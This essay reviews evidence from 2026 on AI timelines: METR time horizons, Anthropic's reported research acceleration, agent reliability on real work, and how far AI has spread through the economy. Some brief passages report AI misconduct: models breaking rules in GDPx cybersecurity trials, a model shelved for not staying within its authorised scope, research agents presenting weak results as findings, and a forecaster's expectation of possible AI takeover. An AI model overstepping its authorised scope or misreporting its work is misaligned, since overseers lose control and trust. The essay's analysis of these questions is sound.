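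Software progress needs researchers and computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, quadrupling the researchers' labour only doubles the rate of progress. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, but she says a much higher or lower figure is plausible, and the match could easily be luck.

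Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace of progress by 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. That speed-up put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

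Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define as AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median forecast for its arrival moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
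|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations from their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

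The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. They depend heavily on information from one company, so an error in it could move several dates at once. The last method has a further problem, because when a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the few simulations that predicted it may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model failed but reached no firm conclusion.

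A surprising measurement also deserves some suspicion. Suppose a reader thought there was a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times. Suppose also that METR had a 60% chance of reporting this if it was true, and a 10% chance if it was false. After the report, the reader should put the probability at only 20%. If METR had just a 2% chance of reporting it when it was false, the probability would be about 56%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how reliable the redacted evidence is, which almost nobody outside METR's staff can judge.

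Paul Christiano, who was once sceptical about how fast AI would reach an IMO gold medal, has also changed his views. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. "Potential" could mean a small chance or a large one, so the forecast is more useful as a sign of how worried he is than as a timeline.

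Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He thought that people who updated a lot in November should have done so months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing.

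That last criticism seems a little unfair. The companies have reasons to exaggerate, and it makes sense to wait for an outsider to look at the records. But when several well-known forecasters change their dates because of one report, the new dates shouldn't count as separate evidence for that report.

### Doubts about the acceleration

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up. A company behind its rivals can gain on them by using methods they have already shown to work, but its progress should slow once it catches up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Catching up would also help explain why the estimate for all developers is lower, at 1.4 times.

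Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation, because money also pays for experiments, data and staff. The economists' analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI, so they and METR could both be partly right.

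The acceleration may also not extend beyond work that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warns the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks. If so, progress on the index could double while progress on messier work hardly changed. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest a large gap of this kind, and he argues that it is widening.

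The pace could also slow again. An earlier forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but one of the three trends it plotted slows to a doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. METR can't yet tell whether this has happened, because the strongest models are beyond the range of its tasks. Errors in the other direction are also possible. METR notes that some growth rates at Anthropic had recently risen again, and that the index has sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

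Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, and a speedup of 1.3 or 1.4 times would be compatible with most of these objections. Showing a lasting doubling of the pace across the whole field would require much more evidence.

### What this means for medians of 2030 and 2040

Estimating an AGI date from time horizons requires choosing how long a horizon would be enough. If, for illustration, AGI requires an agent that can do a working year of software work, about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to double 7.4 times from its February 2026 level of 12 hours.

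METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, so suppose also that a year of real work requires a horizon 100 times longer. That adds only 6.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | 2,000 hours on METR's tasks | With the hundredfold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 months (twice the recent pace) | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 4.5 months (pace from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6) | Late 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | Mid-2030 | Spring 2034 |

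A forecaster who moved their median to about 2030 back in 2022 is within a few years of all these dates. For a median of 2040 to fit, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about a year even with the penalty, and to almost two years without it. Growth could slow that much if chips, money or electricity ran short. The gap between METR's tasks and real work may also keep growing, in which case a fixed penalty is too small.

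Someone with a median of 2040 can also reject the threshold, because an agent that could do a year of programming might still be unable to run a laboratory, repair a machine or learn a job from its colleagues. Cotra's 2040 date was for transformative AI, which has to change the world and not just finish a long task. But as a forecast of AI that could do most work on a computer, 2040 now looks too late, and 2030 looks about right if the recent pace holds. If Anthropic's acceleration is real and spreads to other developers, even 2030 will prove too late.

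## How reliably AI agents do real work

An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon fails at half of all two-hour tasks, and few employers would keep a worker who failed that often. People who think the 2022 updates were an overreaction consider this the central fact about AI agents. When a program can check the result, developers can train on the task and an agent can keep trying until the check passes, but most jobs contain few tasks like that. Demonstrations hide how often agents fail, because a company can run an agent many times and publish the best attempt.

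Ramez Naam quantifies this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that on real work inside AI companies, agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, estimates based on benchmark scores had implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

### How small errors add up

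Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job properly about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and one who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so about 90% of the time. Over ten steps, either worker would probably make no mistakes, which is one reason short demonstrations reveal so little about reliability on long jobs.

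The calculation assumes that nobody catches the mistakes. If the first worker catches and fixes nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and success on the whole job rises from 37% to 90%, even though the worker makes just as many mistakes at each step.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that write a set of tests, then keep changing their code until the tests pass, so an early mistake rarely matters. The author had agents do what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code was poor. As of March 2026, the author put the 50% horizon at between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

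Even on those tasks, the author expected the 90% horizon to be only hours or days at the end of the year. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the author put the 50% horizon at a third to a half of the one METR measures. Agents often made bad choices and didn't recognise them as bad, so they couldn't correct them. The author thought their judgement was improving much more slowly than their other abilities.

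### The 80% time horizon

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the task length at which its fitted curve gives an agent an 80% chance of success. The o3 and GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks, and the last row uses the enlarged set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
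| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons isn't closing. It has mostly grown with the trend, apart from a jump with Opus 4.5, and is now far wider in hours. The last ratio, for Mythos Preview, is uncertain because METR can't measure horizons above 16 hours well, and Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as about four hours. But the 80% horizon grew about ninefold in the year between o3 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon lies between the 50% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so on METR's tasks, 80% success at that task length came roughly five to eight months after 50% success.

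If agents made mistakes at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the table it is between a fifth and a tenth. Agents therefore fail at many short tasks for reasons other than accumulated mistakes, such as being unable to do them at all. They also do better on very long tasks than the 100-step calculation suggests.

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview to 99% success gives a horizon of about four minutes. Reaching 16 hours at that success rate would take almost eight more doublings, or about three years at the recent pace of one every 4.5 months. The curve is a poor guide this far from its midpoint, because a handful of faulty tasks could determine the result, but the calculation gives some idea of how long it might take to reach high reliability.

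These gaps can also lead people to underestimate progress. *AI 2027* projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, a commenter under tdo's post called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario. The commenter was right about the date, since Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November, but Mythos Preview had reached three or four hours by April 2026.

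### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether an agent helps someone who already knows the job, which a benchmark can't show. It paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI had sped them up. The best models at the time already had 50% horizons of an hour or more.

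METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals for both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9%.

By then the experiment was becoming unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some volunteers. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

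METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured, because the missing tasks were often the ones where AI helps most. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing a "material acceleration" from recent models, which the intervals alone don't establish. The first trial remains good evidence that early-2025 AI could slow experts down while they believed it was speeding them up, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of late-2026 agents.

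Company data suggest larger gains but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that this implies coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

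### Agents as researchers

Writing code is only part of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the rest by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, and computing power for experiments. The two papers' original authors then graded the results as they would any submission.

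The agents' two papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled the human authors' ideas. But they tested those ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction much after that.

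Both agents also had plenty of chances to recover. Each used less than half of its model budget. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Small errors that compound don't explain this kind of failure, and more time or feedback might not have fixed it.

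Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the result describes the middle of 2026 better than the end.

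*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI posted in September, gives broader figures on how the company's own researchers use agents. It reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An update followed on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the estimated success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates.

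| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months and the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Both of the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, so they deserve little trust by themselves. But Naam, who used OpenAI's more detailed figures, also found slow growth at 80% between June and October. (His 16 minutes includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the exact match with the table is luck.)

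This is the best evidence that the 2022 updates were an overreaction, because here the gap is widening. One possible explanation is that as the agents improved, researchers gave them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the figures, but OpenAI meant that the improvement might look too large.

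Naam's 33-fold gap is also uncertain, because he compares OpenAI's tasks with a horizon inferred from a capability index. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured, Mythos Preview's, is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Much of that 12-fold gap could come from differences in who was timed, since an expert may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. But OpenAI's October agents were probably more capable than Mythos Preview, so 12 is likely too low.

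The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Paid projects and the newest models

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is about as close as a benchmark gets to paid work. It covers 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers, including animations, floor plans, web apps and product designs. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the professional's.

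When the index was released, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best pass rate had risen sixfold, but a client would still reject about five in six of the top agent's projects.

Some of the failures look like successes at first. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. The Center built an AI judge, which accepted about 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6%. Catching a failure like the bathroom one requires opening the 3D file in professional software, which agents are still weak at.

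Computer use shows how much the choice of test matters. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, slightly above the human baseline of 72.4%. Live Science reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is now the state of the art. But the Center for AI Safety says operating computer programs is agents' weakest skill on projects that require specialist software and professional-quality results.

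The freelance projects also show the limits of time horizons. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They failed to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a trained musician, but could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Task length may therefore be the wrong measure to extrapolate when forecasting progress outside software.

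*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents built on more recent models on eleven kinds of valuable professional work, from chip design to finance, and the best scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* identifies it as Claude Opus 5.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores, and Astra would come first if the three fields where the filters interfered were excluded.

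A score of 12% partly reflects how hard the designers made the tasks, and it will probably rise quickly, as scores on earlier tests did. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index or two similar tests wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession, because their tasks are so well defined and self-contained. For instance, real clients change the brief halfway through, but the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client.

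Reliability also includes following instructions. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 attempts in the GDPx cybersecurity trials. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

### When an unreliable worker is worth having

People make mistakes too, and most organisations already check their work. The human baseline on OSWorld-Verified implies that people failed more than a quarter of the tasks. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. People take this as a reason to get more than one review, not as evidence that researchers can't review papers.

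An agent that often fails can still save time if its failures are quick to detect. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did in October. If explaining the task and checking the result takes half an hour, and the person redoes every failure, the task takes about 2.1 hours on average. If explaining and checking takes an hour and a half, the average is about 3.1 hours, which is longer than working without the agent. The agent saves time only when explaining and checking takes less time than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task alone.

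That rule fits the evidence fairly well. The developers in the first METR trial knew their projects well, so they could do the work quickly themselves and had high standards for anything an AI wrote. Researchers at OpenAI can choose what to delegate, and they seem to find it worthwhile. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. But some of the same researchers complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

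The rule also shows why an agent can be useful without being close to replacing a worker. It depends on a skilled person who can recognise bad work and redo the task. If the company dismisses that person, the failures go straight to the customer. Checking also gets harder as the work improves, because the remaining errors look right.

### Which forecasts the gap rules out

An AI that could take over most remote jobs would not fail five in six freelance projects. This failure rate is strong evidence against predictions of AGI in that sense by 2025 or 2026, including those made by people impressed by GPT-4's exam results. It is also a reason to doubt that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had sensible first ideas but judged poorly what would make a publishable result, and based on OpenAI's October figures, a great deal would have to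 improve within a year.

For the typical 2022 update the picture is different. The changes in OpenAI's success rates between March and October can give a date for year-long tasks of 2,000 hours. If 50% success is enough, the trend reaches them in late 2030. If the standard is 80%, it reaches them around 2047. That second date is extremely fragile, since lowering the October rate for longer tasks from 35% to 34% brings it forward to 2037. (A lower rate on long tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, which raises its estimate for short ones.)

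Cotra's median of 2040 lies comfortably between those dates. She was right by either standard to move it earlier than 2050, because agents now do hours of real research work at least sometimes, while GPT-4, released seven months after her update, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. The reliability data mainly weaken the argument that she didn't move it far enough. That argument depends on 50% horizons and benchmark scores. If the 80% horizon on real work keeps growing as slowly as it seems to have in 2026, a median of 2040 could be about right.

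## How far AI has spread through the economy

An agent that saves its users time can still take years to reach most workplaces. This spread into ordinary use, called diffusion, matters more to some of the 2022 forecasts than to others. Cotra's 2040 and Barnett's 2047 were dates for TAI, which depends on AI's effect on the world, so slow adoption could make both dates too early even if the technology arrives on time. The Metaculus questions and the fire-alarm post were about what AI systems could do, so a system that passed the Metaculus tests would resolve the question even if no employer used it.

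### Why adoption might take decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate, superintelligent species. They don't mean to belittle AI, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

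*AI as Normal Technology* separates steps that forecasts tend to merge. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people then adopt the products and slowly change how they work. Narayanan gives an example of each step in slides with the same title. The language model is the method, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people might expect software tailored to each of them.

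A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital needs much longer to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Electricity is the usual precedent for this lag. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

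The thesis that AI is a normal technology doesn't require AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that people who had come to share their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Only evidence about adoption and its effects can support or refute the thesis, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it, and a disappointing model wouldn't support it.

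Kapoor and Narayanan made their latest statement on 10 November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology". They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit social transformation more than AI's abilities do. This does not amount to dismissing the 2022 forecasters. An earlier forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, complained that the view seems to allow for AGI, or something very like it, within a few decades, and that "normal" is the wrong word for that.

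### Whether AI would have to wait

Many people doubt that the old precedents apply to AI, because an AI that can do whole jobs could do much of the work of its own installation, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and sees no reason why it wouldn't, since developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train on the recordings. That may be right about where AI ends up, but it is little help in estimating how long the process will take. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, grants that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035 and objects mainly to calling AI normal on that basis.

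In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He shortens the estimate because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. Firms that bought computers also had to hire people to run and secure them, but AGI could do that work itself. He allows for a gap of more than three years mainly because of regulation, although he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

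Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and adding ten years gives 2044. His most likely scenario is faster, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. He also thinks AI will probably surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within about four years of AGI. If so, superhuman AI would exist while many offices still worked much as they do now.

Cotra's 2022 argument does not depend on ordinary adoption. AI research takes place in a handful of companies, and they can use their own models the day they finish training them. If AI speeds up that research enough, other companies will get far more capable systems than the ones they were slowly learning to use. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this speedup has begun.

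Narayanan had argued against this in September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude was leading. He pointed out that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that even an automated process may not produce faster progress. In his view, as AI takes over every task that someone can specify, the work that is hard to specify is left to people and sets the pace. He predicted that automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden change. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled falls far short of an explosion, but it is evidence that the people at Anthropic limit progress less than his argument suggests.

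### Counting the firms that use AI

The longest official series on AI use by American firms comes from a U.S. Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks. The *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in six panels. Each panel answers once every 12 weeks, so consecutive readings come from different firms, and a change of half a percentage point between them means little.

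The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function. The early readings below come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Reading | What the question covered | Firms using AI |
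|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| Mid-November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.5% |
| Early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| Early November 2026 | Any business function, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

Most of the jump in November 2025 must come from the question's broader wording, since firms can't have changed their habits that much in a few weeks. Under the new wording, the share then rose by 7.3 points in less than eleven months, with about 70% of that rise coming after early May. At the average pace over that period, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029, or sooner if the recent speed-up lasts.

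The odd last row follows an order from President Trump that federal agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the questionnaire adopted the new name on 19 October, with a note giving the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey afterwards. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise, but the change makes the newest readings harder to compare with the old ones.

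Small changes in this series have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show AI use falling among companies with at least 250 employees. According to Willison, about 30% of these companies reported using AI in February 2026, under the new question, and about 40% did by October.

Counting firms also understates how many people work where AI is used, because most firms are tiny. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. Use also varies widely by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates of about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail.

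Other counts are far higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites an index in which more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, and they are probably keener on new software than the average business. The index also misses free tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, the gain would be less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

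AI has reached a large share of firms, but most of them so far use it for only a small part of their work. The highest adoption figure comes from small firms whose owners had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of these firms use AI but only 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations.

Four years after ChatGPT, AI adoption isn't obviously behind that of the personal computer, and Alexander thinks it is ahead by nearly every measure. Firms at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI, but they no longer do, according to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study described by TechInformed. The study compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In the autumn of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025,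 just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% did.

Forecasts for the next few years look more like steady growth in AI use than a sudden takeover. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 20.3% of its members' firms used AI in 2025 and expects roughly 45% to use it by the end of the decade, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

### More use than profit

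The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for its 2026 report on AI. Only 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. But *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a digest of the survey by the software vendor Fullstory, reports that 44% were scaling AI across the whole organisation, up from 38%. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

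That 37% is disappointing for anyone who expected deployment to pay off quickly, but it doesn't measure productivity. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tools, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. The figure also counts respondents who see any effect, so it doesn't show the size of the effect.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They answered before the 2026 models came out, so the survey is better evidence about the first three years after ChatGPT than about the fourth.

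AI's effects should show up first in software. He et al. reported that pull requests, the code changes that developers submit for review, doubled at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

In a simple model, their numbers could both be right. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and planning, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 77% as long as before, and the team can put out 30% more of them. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. This limit illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which would fail once AI could do the planning, review and testing as well, because the limit would disappear.

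Downloads may be the most informative of the three measures. Users have limited time and already have plenty of apps, so more software doesn't necessarily make anyone better off.

### Jobs and growth

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, which ended in February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. If these percentages cover every firm, most of the 95.7% had no AI that could have affected jobs. The Goldman Sachs survey separates out owners who use AI, and 84% of them reported no change in their workforce, while 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

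Averages like these could hide harm to particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who have tracked young workers since 2025, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. It makes sense that young people would be affected first, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, and the tasks it gives beginners are often the ones AI does best.

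The timing may also be a coincidence. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, just as technology companies were ending a hiring boom that had begun in the pandemic. Both changes would hurt junior programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI. Comparing people within the same firm removes shocks that hit the whole firm, but it can't rule out that managers had hired too many junior programmers. The gap is reasonable evidence that AI has begun to affect hiring, but it is a poor measure of the size of the effect.

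By October 2026, AI had produced no large effect on GDP, as Todd and most other forecasters had expected. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. An extra half a point of productivity growth a year would be a large gain by ordinary standards. But the predicted boost to output is less than 0.3% a year, while Barnett's definition of TAI requires the world economy to grow by more than 30% in a single year.

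### Revenue that beat the forecasts

AI companies' sales, however, appear to have grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July, more than three times what they and xAI together were earning at the end of 2025.

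Even *AI 2027*, one of the boldest forecasts, underestimated AI revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may well prove too high.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Reuters attributed Anthropic's $65 billion to a single unnamed source, and Axios's September figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI also came from unnamed sources. Better figures for Anthropic should be available soon, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentions its stock-market listing on 19 November and listed companies have to publish audited accounts. But the errors in the current figures would have to be very large for the superforecasters' forecast to be correct.

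Revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. Firms may be spending more because AI helps them in ways that profit surveys miss, or because they expect it to help later and are afraid of falling behind. If they are spending mostly on that expectation, spending could drop as quickly as it rose. The revenue is also small compared with the world economy. A year of 30% growth would add roughly $35 trillion to world output, about 350 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

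Slow adoption of AI could also slow its development. According to a Federal Reserve report cited by Arab News, borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, five times the 2023 total. Lenders expect customers to arrive within years, not decades. If they stopped lending, training budgets would stop growing. Cotra's 2022 forecast assumed that progress would slow if the investment boom ended before transformative AI arrived.

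### What the 2022 forecasters had expected

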